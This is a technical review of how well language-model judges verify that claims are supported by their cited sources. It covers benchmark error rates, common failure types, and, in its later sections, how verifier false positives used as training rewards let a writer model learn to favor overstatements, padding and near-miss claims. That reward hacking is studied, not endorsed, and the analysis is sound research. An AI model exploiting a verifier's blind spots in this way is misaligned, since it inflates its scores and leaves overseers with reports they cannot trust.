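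| Questions | Facts | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the prompts | 428 | 22% | 4% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 404 | 53% | 0% |
| Real patient cases from a hospital tumor board | 519 | 54% | 1% |
| Neurology | 474 | 48% | 0% |

The abstract's "80% hallucination detection rate" matches only the first row. On new questions, GPT-4o missed about half of the false facts. Its false-positive rate more than doubled on questions not used for tuning, although Vladika and colleagues say that the neurology results rule out overfitting. During tuning, adding four worked examples raised the share of false facts caught from 44% to 78%, but lowered the share of "false" verdicts that were correct from 95% to 61%.

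The rates are rough because false facts were rare. The four physicians who rated the second set classed about 3% of its facts as hallucinated or inaccurate, perhaps a dozen in all. All four agreed in 85% of cases, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to the imbalanced labels, which do lower kappa. Still, a value that low means the physicians seldom agreed on which verdicts were wrong, and the false-positive rate depends on those cases.

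### Google's judges for long documents

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, tests whether a model's long answer is fully supported by a document the model was given. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000, or about 20,000 words. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), 29% of them are medical and 22% legal. LLM judges read the whole answer, and a single unsupported claim makes it fail. They also disqualify evasive answers, because a vague answer can easily avoid unsupported claims.

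Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, checked the three original judges against human labels on about 400 answers. The published rates are consistent with 344 grounded answers and 62 ungrounded ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) later replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and tested both sets of judges on 320 other answers, 68 of them ungrounded. The table gives the false-positive rate, then the false-negative rate. Its second column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

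| Judge | First test set | December 2025 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% / 5% | 85% / 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% / 11% | 72% / 21% |
| GPT-4o | 32% / 17% | 71% / 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not tested | 51% / 17% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 32% / 27% |

The old judges did far worse on the new answers, where their accuracy was close to chance. The new set may contain subtler errors, perhaps because better models wrote the answers, but the judges' prompts may also have differed. GPT-5's balanced accuracy on the new set is 70%, about the same as the old judges had on the first set. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest verifier tested in this section's studies.

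The prompt mattered as much as the model. Across seven prompts, GPT-4o's false-positive rate on the first set ranged from 18% to 98%. For each judge, Jacovi and colleagues kept the prompt with the best macro-F1, a measure that Collot and colleagues advise against using to choose a judge. A different prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 72% for the one they kept. It would have accepted 13 of the 62 ungrounded answers instead of 28, but rejected 77 grounded answers instead of 39.

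The original benchmark used several judges because models rated their own answers about 3% higher than other models' answers on average. The revised benchmark averages the scores of two new judges, but they differ in strictness. Of the 320 answers, people judged 79% to be grounded, Gemini 2.5 Flash 77% and GPT-5 64%. The two models' average, 70%, is nine points below the human figure.

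## Which errors recur: missed details, partial support, paraphrase and numbers

Li and colleagues read 321 wrong verdicts that GPT-3.5 gave on AttributionBench after reasoning about each claim. In two-thirds of them, the model had overlooked or misread a detail. GPT-3.5 is a 2023 model, but the few counts of later models' errors point to the same weakness.

### What GPT-3.5 got wrong on AttributionBench

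For four of the seven datasets, Li and colleagues read 25 false positives and 25 false negatives. For the other three, which are the smallest, they read every error. They sorted the errors by cause:

| Cause | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked or misread detail | 66.0% | 212 |
| Missing information or an unclear reference | 15.6% | 50 |
| Doubtful label | 11.2% | 36 |
| Other, such as arithmetic or common sense | 7.2% | 23 |

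The first cause covers figures, dates, names and places, as well as events and logical connections. Among the false positives with this cause, GPT-3.5 overlooked a detail of the claim in 43% and drew a wrong inference from the source in 41%. Among the false negatives, it misread or ignored a detail in the source in 46% and failed to make an inference or summary that a person would make easily in 39%.

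Li and colleagues illustrate the false positives with a claim that a man "was once an important member of the Party but became a traitor." The source says only that he "seems to have been a Party leader" and lost the regime's favor. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim because it equated falling out of favor with becoming a traitor, but a leader can lose favor by backing the wrong colleague, without betraying anyone. The rest of the claim matches the source fairly well, which probably made "traitor" easier to accept. The claim also drops the word "seems", which GPT-3.5's explanation doesn't mention.

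Some of the 321 errors are debatable. One claim is that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The cited article is about that season and says that "Pickler" and her partner won. The annotator rejected the claim and GPT-3.5 accepted it. Li and colleagues explain that the surname alone is ambiguous, but most readers would probably accept the claim too.

The sample also underrepresents false positives, which made up 57% of its errors but 71% of the roughly 920 errors GPT-3.5 made across the full test sets. If overlooked details are more common among false positives than among false negatives, their share of all the errors is higher than the sample's 66%.

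### The same mistakes in later models

*Verifying the Verifiers* reports a smaller count of errors, from stronger models. Seo and colleagues classified the 68 clear errors they found in judgments by GPT-4o and three other models. The next table compares these with GPT-3.5's false positives.

| What went wrong | GPT-3.5: false positives involving details | Later models: 68 errors of both types |
|---|---|---|
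| Overlooked a detail of the claim | 43% | 47.1% |
| Misread the source or inferred too much | 41% | 45.6% |
| Made a numerical error | not counted separately | 7.3% |
| Not specified | 16% | none |

In both studies, overlooked details are about as common as misreadings and unjustified inferences. The 45.6% combines two of Seo and colleagues' categories, misinterpretation of the evidence (36.8%) and over-generalization (8.8%).

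But the 68 errors are not a random sample, because Seo and colleagues read only the disagreements that passed GPT-4o-mini's checks on the reasoning and left out roughly 350 others. The errors they read had convincing explanations, and errors with less convincing explanations may be of other kinds.

### Partial support: one part goes unchecked

One of the 68 claims is that the co-founder of ByKolles Racing, the youngest son of Romulus Kolles, used to run the Spyker Formula One team, which its owners sold and renamed at the end of 2007. The source supports nearly all of this but doesn't say he is the youngest son. GPT-4o checked the claim part by part, but in its explanation it changed "youngest son" to "one of the sons", found support for that, and accepted the whole claim.

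Breaking a claim into parts doesn't guarantee that the verifier checks each part as written, and a second model doesn't necessarily catch the mistake. One of GPT-4o-mini's checks was for overlooked details, but it passed all 32 explanations that overlooked one.

Thakur and colleagues saw the same problem when GPT-4o judged the TREC answers. It sometimes failed to evaluate the whole sentence, especially the end, and so tended to choose "full support". Qualifications such as "in mice" or "during the first year" often come at the end of an English sentence, so GPT-4o could miss the words that limit a claim.

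Of the sentences that NIST graders had marked as partly supported, GPT-4o marked 40% as fully supported, compared with 17% of those the graders had marked as unsupported. Some of the 40% are graders' mistakes, but a gap this large suggests that a verifier is much more likely to accept a whole sentence when the source supports part of it.

Human graders also miss unsupported details. One TREC answer says that the age difference contributed to Taylor Swift's breakup with Jake Gyllenhaal, and that her relationships with people her own age, such as Joe Jonas, went more smoothly. The part of the cited passage that Thakur and colleagues quote is only about Gyllenhaal. The human grader graded the answer as fully supported, and GPT-4o graded it as partially supported, which looks like the better grade.

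Newer models still seem to have more trouble detecting missing support than direct contradiction. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) found this pattern across several models tested on 3,396 legal claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers add after a citation to say what the case held. Each is labelled supported, refuted or not found. The best models were right on up to 97% of the claims, but models accepted some unsupported claims even when they had the full text of the decision.

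Yue and colleagues found the reverse in 2023, when GPT-4 did worst on contradictions. The two studies used different models and subject matter, and either could explain the different results. The newer result is more worrying for citation checking, because citations that support only part of a claim are probably more common than citations that contradict it.

In the studies covered earlier, splitting each claim and judging the parts separately helped mainly with multi-sentence summaries, and it made some models too strict.

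### Paraphrase: similar words, different meaning

A claim almost never repeats its source exactly, so a verifier has to decide which changes in wording preserve the meaning. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o can confuse phrases with similar meanings, such as "police" and "security specialists". It could therefore accept a claim that police guarded a building because the cited page mentions private guards.

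In another example from Seo and colleagues, the claim is that a city council "unanimously approved" closing an alley so that a local company could expand. The source is a transcript of the meeting, which ends with "motion carries". The verifier, o3-mini, noted that nobody had spoken against the motion and concluded that the vote was unanimous. That may well be true, but a motion can also carry on a split vote.

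The measured rates for this kind of mistake are the 41% and 45.6% in the table above, but both include plain misreadings as well as changes of wording. For example, one newspaper story calls a lion "the hunter", and a summary says that a camera's click alerted the lion "to the hunter's presence". o3-mini interpreted "the hunter" as the photographer and accepted the summary.

Verifiers also make the opposite error, marking down a fair paraphrase. A TREC answer says that Taylor Swift dated the 17-year-old Taylor Lautner when she was 20, and that this was controversial because of their ages. The cited passage gives both ages and says the relationship was "possibly illegal in many states". The human grader judged the claim fully supported, but GPT-4o judged it only partially supported, which Thakur and colleagues count as a mistake. "Controversial" is a reasonable summary of the passage, although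 the word doesn't appear in the part they quote.

GPT-4o also sometimes judged a sentence partially supported when it only shared a theme with the passage. This does little harm if only "full support" counts as a pass, but it raises a system's average score because TREC gives half a point for partial support. Thakur and colleagues describe these mistakes but do not count them, so we cannot tell which is the most common.

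Errors can be hard to tell from judgment calls here. Seo and colleagues treated the claim that a company had apologized for a tweet it called a joke as ambiguous and set it aside, while Li and colleagues counted the "traitor" verdict as a plain error. Both verdicts go a step beyond the source. Most people would agree that "traitor" goes further, but a different team could have classified these cases differently and reported a different error rate.

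### Numbers: altered figures, rounding and tables

AttributionBench gives no separate share for number errors because it splits them between two categories. Li and colleagues count missed figures and dates under overlooked details (66.0%), and mistakes with numerical operations under other causes (7.2%).

Li and colleagues seem to have put at least one number error under a third heading, doubtful labels. Their example is the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The evidence says that by 2026, Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". The annotator accepted the claim, but GPT-3.5 rejected it and gave the last appearance as 1994. Li and colleagues write that nobody could reach the annotator's verdict from this evidence. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the label looks right and the model seems to have failed to do the subtraction.

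The later models' 7.3% is only five errors out of 68. Number errors may be rare in such counts because few of the claims depend on a calculation.

Wang and colleagues tested directly how verifiers handle numbers. They took supported claims from an entailment dataset and had a language model edit the numbers, dates and quantities in them. Some edits changed the meaning, such as "22 June 1990" to "22 July 1990" or "at least one" to "at most one", and a verifier should reject these claims. Others changed only the form, such as "100" to "one hundred", and a verifier should still accept them.

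AlignScore separated supported from unsupported claims with an ROC AUC of 86.4, far better than chance, but it can badly misjudge individual claims. For a source that gives the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains as "about 2,000 ft", it scored the claim "2,000 ft" at 0.98 and the claim "2000 ft", without the comma, at 0.02. Wang and colleagues' model, LIM-RA, reached 91.8 after training on edited numbers. The same procedure produced its training and test examples, so the improvement may be smaller on mistakes that real writers make.

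Verifiers differ widely in how strictly they treat rounded numbers. GrayFacts, the set of debatable claims, includes 16 whose support depends on numerical precision, such as "around 198 pounds" for 197.9. Without worked examples in the prompt, o1 accepted all 16, GPT-4o accepted 14, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11 and MiniCheck 7B 5. With worked examples and a stricter instruction, GPT-4o accepted 9.

These are not error rates, because the right answer is debatable. The way Seo and colleagues chose the set also favors claims that large models accept. But MiniCheck would probably reject claims with rounded figures much more often than o1 would.

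Verifiers can also miscount rows in tables. In one of the 68 errors, the source is a data file from a malaria vaccine trial with 20 volunteers. Of the 14 who received the vaccine, 5 were infected, as were all 6 in the placebo group. The claim is that the infection rates differ by 0.643, which is correct (1 − 5/14). GPT-4o listed the vaccine group as rows 0 to 13, which is 14 people, but wrote that there were 13, calculated a difference of 0.615 and rejected the claim.

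A verifier that could run a short program would avoid this mistake. Li and colleagues suggest that external tools could fix numerical errors more easily than overlooked details.

### Claims that take several steps

To check the malaria claim, a verifier has to count, divide, subtract and round, and a mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong. If a verifier gets each of the four steps right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right about 66% of the time. Small verifiers do noticeably worse on claims like this.

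The next table gives macro-F1 scores on ClearFacts, the set of 1,590 claims with corrected labels, split by source dataset. The multi-step claims are mostly in Hover, where evidence comes from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench, where it comes from tables and other structured data. ClearCheck is an eight-billion-parameter verifier that Seo and colleagues trained, and o1 had nine worked examples in its prompt.

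| Part of ClearFacts | Claims | MiniCheck 7B | ClearCheck | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact datasets | 982 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 90.9 |
| SciFact | 89 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| Hover | 281 | 76.8 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| CoverBench | 238 | 60.0 | 67.9 | 78.5 |

MiniCheck trails o1 by about four points on the first two parts, by 11 on Hover and by more than 18 on CoverBench. Random guessing would score about 50, so MiniCheck is only slightly useful on CoverBench.

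The main text of *Verifying the Verifiers* gives a smaller gap on CoverBench, 59.3 for MiniCheck against 75.1 for o1. The table above uses the appendix scores, which are probably more reliable because they better match the published overall scores of 81.2 for MiniCheck and 88.7 for o1. Weighted by the number of claims, the appendix scores average 81.1 and 88.6, while the main-text scores average 77.8 and 84.3.

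CoverBench is also hard for large models. Worked examples raised o1's score on the LLM-AggreFact claims from 85.4 to 90.9 but lowered it on CoverBench from 81.9 to 78.5. Seo and colleagues suggest that nine examples can't cover the variety of formats in CoverBench. The stricter instruction that came with the examples may also have contributed to the drop.

ClearCheck shows that training can close some of the gap. Seo and colleagues generated claims that need several documents:

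1. A language model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs."
2. It asks a question about that fact, such as what a computer program is, and answers it from another article.
3. It repeats this to build a list of linked facts, then writes a claim that combines them.
4. To make an unsupported claim, the researchers remove some of the articles or change a detail.

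Adding 25,200 of these examples to 57,000 from ANLI raised the same model's main-text scores from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, but by one point or less on the other two parts. Some of the gain on Hover could come from the shared use of Wikipedia. That is less likely for CoverBench, where the claims are about structured data. Practice in combining facts therefore seems to help even when the format is new, although ClearCheck is still more than ten points behind o1 on CoverBench.

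### Changing one detail at a time

Reviewing a verifier's errors by hand depends on the reader's judgment and on labels that may be wrong. Some researchers instead take a supported claim and change one detail, so they know the right verdict in advance.

Wang and colleagues did this with names as well as numbers. They had a language model change one or two letters in the names of people and organizations, and AlignScore's AUC was 64.3, where chance is 50. It gave a score of 0.99 to a claim about "Archduchess Marie Louise" and 0.97 to the same claim about "Archduchess Mari Louze". Training on cleaner data without altered names didn't help (64.0), but adding altered names to the training data raised the AUC to 84.8.

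The low scores somewhat overstate the practical problem, because many of the altered names look like spelling mistakes, and a careful reader might accept "Mari Louze" as the same person. Swapping in a different real person would be a fairer test of the mistake that matters most. Like the number test, this test covers models from 2024 or earlier.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) leaves the answer unchanged and edits the source. A language model picks a value that decides the answer and rewrites every passage that states or implies it. For example, a local history page might now say that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1934, while the answer still says 1931. This catches a judge that relies on its memory, because the old answer may still be true even though the source no longer supports it. Only 15 of the 300 records in the pool change a negation or a modal word such as "may", which is too few for a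 reliable error rate. A result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way.

Researchers can run a similar test on legal citations by changing the citation and keeping the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), the easy version replaces the cited case with one from a different document. The medium version uses another case from the same document, so the doctrine and vocabulary still match. The hard version changes only the page number. These levels are useful because verifiers tend to treat shared wording as evidence of support, as Godbole and Jia found. The researchers who built the legal test don't claim that the altered citations resemble the errors language models make when drafting legal text.

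Certainty is harder to test because it comes in degrees. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models change the certainty of text they rewrite, uses 160 pairs of medical sentences in which the second sentence keeps, raises or lowers the certainty of the first. Its judge finds the observation that the two sentences share, then compares how certain each one is. The judge generally followed clear shifts, but subtle ones remained ambiguous.

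The researchers call this quality control rather than validation, because they used the same pairs to refine the prompt and had no independent human labels. Still, subtle shifts probably matter most for citations, since a report is more likely to drop a "may" than to turn a doubtful finding into a proven one.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark from Yale and IBM, tests the strongest recent models. To build it, a language model took reports and working steps from research agents and planted one error in each, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that the error was in the altered copy and not in the original, with a kappa of 0.86. A judge scores both versions separately and succeeds only if it gives the original a strictly higher score.

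| Judge | Errors of faithfulness in reports (83 pairs) | All report errors (200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.8% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1% | 32.5% |

These figures can't be compared with the accuracy of a verifier that checks one claim against one source, because the judge reads a whole report and a tie counts as a failure. One altered sentence in a long report may not change a score on a coarse scale, even if the judge notices it. A result below 50% doesn't mean the judge is worse than guessing, because the figures don't separate ties from cases where the altered report scored higher. With 83 pairs, each figure in the first column also has a margin of error of about ten points.

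But the results do show that a 2026 model scoring a whole report often misses a single unfaithful passage. Judging smaller pieces worked better than judging everything at once, which favors checking a report claim by claim.

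## What a false-positive rate means when the verdict is a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model that writes reports answers the same request several times. A verifier scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A false positive in a citation filter lets one bad citation through, but in training it can also make similar bad citations more common. The harm therefore depends on which claims the verifier wrongly accepts as well as on how many.

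### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a claim earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. Let *s* be the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and *f* the false-positive rate. If a share *p* of the writer's claims are supported, the average reward per claim is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *pJ*,

where *J* = *s* − *f* is the acceptance gap. The verifier therefore shrinks any gain in support by a factor of *J*, as it does when it compares two writers. A balanced accuracy of 75%, a common result on the benchmarks covered so far, means a *J* of 0.5, which halves the signal.

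The *f* at the front of the formula does no harm by itself, because it adds the same amount to every answer's average reward and common training methods only compare answers with one another. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, an answer's "advantage" is its reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If the verifier's errors are random, every unsupported claim has the same chance *f* of passing and every supported claim has the same chance *s*. Supported claims then earn more reward on average whenever *J* = *s* − *f* is above zero, so training should still favor them.

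Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how fast it moves. If *u* is the probability that the writer gives a bad answer, then under GRPO

d*u*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *u*²(1 − *u*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. With *J* above zero, bad answers die out. With *J* at zero the writer drifts, and with *J* below zero the bad answers take over. At *J* = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

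That factor of two leaves out chance, because the equation describes the average over very many answers and real groups are small. Halving *J* halves the average push in each step but leaves the random variation about as large. Taking twice as many steps makes up for the smaller push, but it also adds more random variation. To keep the same ratio of push to random variation, training needs roughly 1/*J*² times as many samples, which is four times as many at *J* = 0.5 and about 31 times as many at 0.18, GPT-4's *J* on ExpertQA without reasoning.

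*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction with the same drawback. A developer who knows *s* and *f* can replace each score *r* with (*r* − *f*)/*J*, which averages 1 for supported claims and 0 for unsupported ones. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, an accepted claim scores 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. The two scores are now 1.43 apart instead of 1, which doubles their variance. At *J* = 0.5, the variance quadruples. Cai and colleagues apply the correction after GRPO standardizes the scores, because standardizing would cancel any earlier shift or rescaling.

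The delay is longer for a writer that is already good. Rad and colleagues find that with a perfect verifier, *u* falls late in training in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, so cutting it tenfold takes about 3.2 times as many steps. If the verifier also rejects some supported claims, *u* falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, and the same cut takes ten times as many. Once nearly every answer is good, most score differences within a group come from wrongful rejections.

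### When the false-positive rate varies by kind of claim

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of supported claims, 12% of outright inventions and 92% of overstatements (the numbers are hypothetical). An overstatement might be "record crowds gathered for the opening of the Harlow Bridge" when the page mentions only crowds. If a tenth of the writer's unsupported claims are overstatements, *f* averages 20% and *J* is 0.7, which looks good. But overstatements earn an average reward of 0.92 and supported claims earn 0.90, so training favors overstatements. With the same verifier, *f* rises to 52% when overstatements make up half of the unsupported claims, and to 84% when they make up nine-tenths.

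Training can favor a kind of unsupported claim even if the verifier accepts it less often than supported claims, because the writer's careful attempts don't always produce supported claims. Suppose 60% of those attempts are supported and the rest are inventions. If the verifier accepts 90% of supported claims and 12% of inventions, careful attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 0.59. Any kind of unsupported claim that passes more often than that earns more. Claims with one unsupported detail are an obvious candidate, because verifiers often miss the detail.

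When a verifier's verdict is the training reward, its average false-positive rate understates the risk. The risk depends on the highest false-positive rate among the kinds of claim the writer can produce.

### Eight attempts at one claim

Suppose the writer can't find support for a claim and makes eight unsupported attempts. If the verifier's false-positive rate *f* is 0.2 and its verdicts are independent, it rejects all eight with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so at least one passes 83% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is 98% at *f* = 0.37, and even at *f* = 0.05 it is 34%.

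If the verifier wrongly passes one attempt and rejects the rest, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so training pushes firmly toward an unsupported claim. If the error was random, a different attempt passes next time and the pushes roughly cancel out. But if the attempt passed because of its wording, the same wording will pass again and the pushes add up.

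Verdicts on answers to the same request are not fully independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training, cites a correlation of 0.53 among a mathematics checker's failures across eight answers. If verdicts were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one pass would be only 20%, but all eight answers would pass together, so there would be no difference between them to learn from.

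### When padding pays

A reward that counts accepted claims encourages the writer to add more of them. Suppose each accepted claim earns one point and each rejected claim loses *c* points. If the verifier's false-positive rate is *f*, an unsupported claim earns *f* − *c*(1 − *f*) points on average. With no penalty for rejection, adding unsupported claims raises the expected reward whenever *f* is above zero. To remove that incentive, *c* must be at least *f*/(1 − *f*), which is 0.59 at *f* = 0.37 and 1.9 at *f* = 0.66, two of GPT-4's false-positive rates on AttributionBench.

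The penalty also has an upper limit. Once *c* exceeds *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 9 at *s* = 0.9, a supported claim loses reward on average. The overstatements above pass 92% of the time, so they would lose reward on average only if the penalty exceeded 11.5. No single penalty can therefore deter a kind of claim that passes more often than supported claims do without also deterring supported claims.

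### Thirty claims and one verdict

Some reward schemes give credit only if every claim in a report passes. At *s* = 0.9, a flawless report with 30 claims passes with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. In a group of eight such reports, at least one would pass only about 29% of the time.

This rule also favors short reports. A flawless three-claim report passes 73% of the time, about 17 times as often as a flawless 30-claim report. At *f* = 0.2, a three-claim report with one unsupported claim passes 16% of the time, still about four times as often as the flawless 30-claim report. For a flawless 30-claim report to pass 90% of the time, *s* would have to be about 99.6%.

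Rewarding the share of accepted claims instead avoids this, but then each mistake lowers the reward only slightly. With *J* = 0.7, one unsupported claim among 30 lowers the expected score by 0.023, while chance alone moves the score of a fully supported report by about 0.055 in either direction.

### A rising pass rate without better support

Suppose 80% of a writer's claims are supported, and the verifier accepts 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. It accepts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%, of all the claims. If training shifts the unsupported claims toward kinds that the verifier accepts, and its false-positive rate rises from 20% to 60%, the pass rate becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%, even though the share of supported claims is still 80%.

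A developer who assumes that *f* is still 0.2 would estimate the supported share at (0.84 − 0.2)/0.7, or 91%. The pass rate can even rise while the supported share falls. If 70% of claims are supported and *f* is 0.6, the pass rate is 81%, above the starting 76%.

### Training runs with planted errors

Experiments mostly agree with the theory about random errors. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python code while randomly flipping some of its scores. Accuracy improved when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, but training on flipped scores didn't catch up with training on clean scores within the two passes through the data that they ran. According to Gupta and Joshi, 20.8% of the model's programs were correct after training on clean scores. At *J* = 0.3, 16.0% were correct when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives,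 so *J* alone doesn't determine the result.

Other models tolerate random errors to very different degrees. Gupta and Joshi cite a Qwen model that reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the scores flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% with no flips. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although *J* was still 0.4.

To test errors that follow a pattern, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so they could track true accuracy while the models trained on a verifier with planted errors:

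- Wrongly rejecting answers in a particular format delayed training. The models learned to avoid that format and reached a similar final accuracy.
- Accepting wrong answers that were close to the right one stalled training. The false-positive rate climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50, after which almost every answer scored 1 and the scores carried little information.
- Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word had effects that depended on the word. One word fitted easily into sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64%. Another came with a bad way of doing the sums, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under a clean verifier.

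The collapse happened even though the false-positive rate was low at the start. Whether a collapse happened depended on how much more reward the model got for using the word and how often it used the word before training. When a word earned the reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

The near-miss experiment seems closest to citation checking, since verifiers often accept a claim with one altered detail. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse when the verifier accepted more near misses on one side of the right answer than on the other. A verifier that accepted them equally on both sides had a higher error rate but caused only a plateau. If the same holds for citations, a verifier that accepts overstatements but rejects understatements could be worse for training than one that accepts both.

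### Errors that grow during training

The false-positive rate doesn't always rise during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on held-out problems. The share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

Language models used as judges have done worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Mahmoud and colleagues used medical scoring criteria in training. Measured against a panel of stronger models, a weak judge accepted 10.3% of the criteria it should have rejected and rejected 6.8% of those it should have accepted, which gives a *J* of about 0.83. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. This is probably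 the closest case to a citation reward, but Gupta and Joshi list it among the results that rest on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

Judges can also become less accurate because the writer improves. In another study from the survey, Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier with no answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, so *f* was 0.32 for the weak models and 0.83 for the strong ones. They tested fixed models, so the result suggests that accuracy could fall this way during training but doesn't show that it does.

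The survey has only a rough guide to how accurate a judge must be. In Yan and colleagues' work, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Most citation verifiers score nearer to 81% than to 92%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Yan's judges checked answers against a reference.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The evidence shows that exploitable errors can ruin training, but it doesn't show how often a report writer would find them.

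### A summarizer trained on an entailment model

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence news summaries and had people grade the results. The reward was the log probability that the article entailed the summary, as estimated by the ANLI-trained T5 model that TRUE tested. A second term penalized the summarizer for drifting from its starting point, and they tried this penalty at two strengths.

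Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per system and were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated by assuming that the verifier accepted every summary the raters called supported. If it rejected some, the true rates are higher.

| Training | Verifier accepts | People say supported | Implied false-positive rate | Average length in tokens |
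|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 50% | 21.7 |
| Ordinary training on accepted examples only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 63% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong drift penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 72% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak drift penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 88% | 17.7 |

Training with the reward doubled the share of summaries that people judged supported, to 56.6%. Raters also found the summaries more concise and better at covering the main point. But the verifier judged 94.7% of the summaries supported, so its score was a poor guide to human judgment, and its implied false-positive rate rose from about 50% to 88%.

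On the same assumption, the share of summaries that the verifier rejected fell from 36% to 5%. The share that it accepted but people called unsupported hardly changed, going from 37% to 38%. So the writer may not have learned to exploit the verifier. Training removed only the mistakes that the verifier could catch, which is enough to raise *f*.

The human sample is small, and the acceptance rates come from the whole test set. But the raters' margin of error of five or six points doesn't change the conclusion, because it would put the final rate between about 86% and 89%.

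Roit and colleagues also examined the remaining mistakes. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries from the weak-penalty run were unsupported. In 28 of them, the problem was a small added detail, such as a name, number, place or job title, that the article didn't mention. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, but the article didn't say so. The verifier had accepted most of these summaries.

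The researchers examined 60 summaries from the strong-penalty run whose verdict changed during training, mostly from rejected to accepted. In 27, the writer had dropped a detail such as a place or a time, and in 13 it had used a broader description, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". Leaving out doubtful details is a reasonable way to avoid errors, but a much smaller writer, with 220 million parameters, left out so much that its summaries were half the length of the references.

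### Judges that developers could use as rewards in 2026

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests eight LLM judges as possible rewards for research agents. The researchers generated a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One altered claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. Six models labelled the 624 claim-citation pairs, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. The sources support only 18.4% of the claims.

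On factual support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, which is too close to rank the judges. The next table gives approximate error rates for five of them, calculated from the published F1 scores and kappas.

| Judge | F1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 3% | 32% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 10% | 19% | 0.72 |
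| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 5% | 33% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 14% | 19% | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 2% | 47% | 0.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have similar F1 scores but would have very different effects as training rewards for a writer. With GPT-OSS, almost any penalty would keep padding from raising the writer's reward, but nearly half of the supported claims would be rejected. GPT-5.4-mini gives a stronger signal but accepts about six times as many unsupported claims. Leung and colleagues warn that this kind of difference doesn't show up in F1.

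These false-positive rates are much lower than GPT-4's on AttributionBench, probably in part because the models are newer. Planted contradictions may also be easier to catch than a writer's own mistakes. Two of the judges, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, had also helped label the claims.

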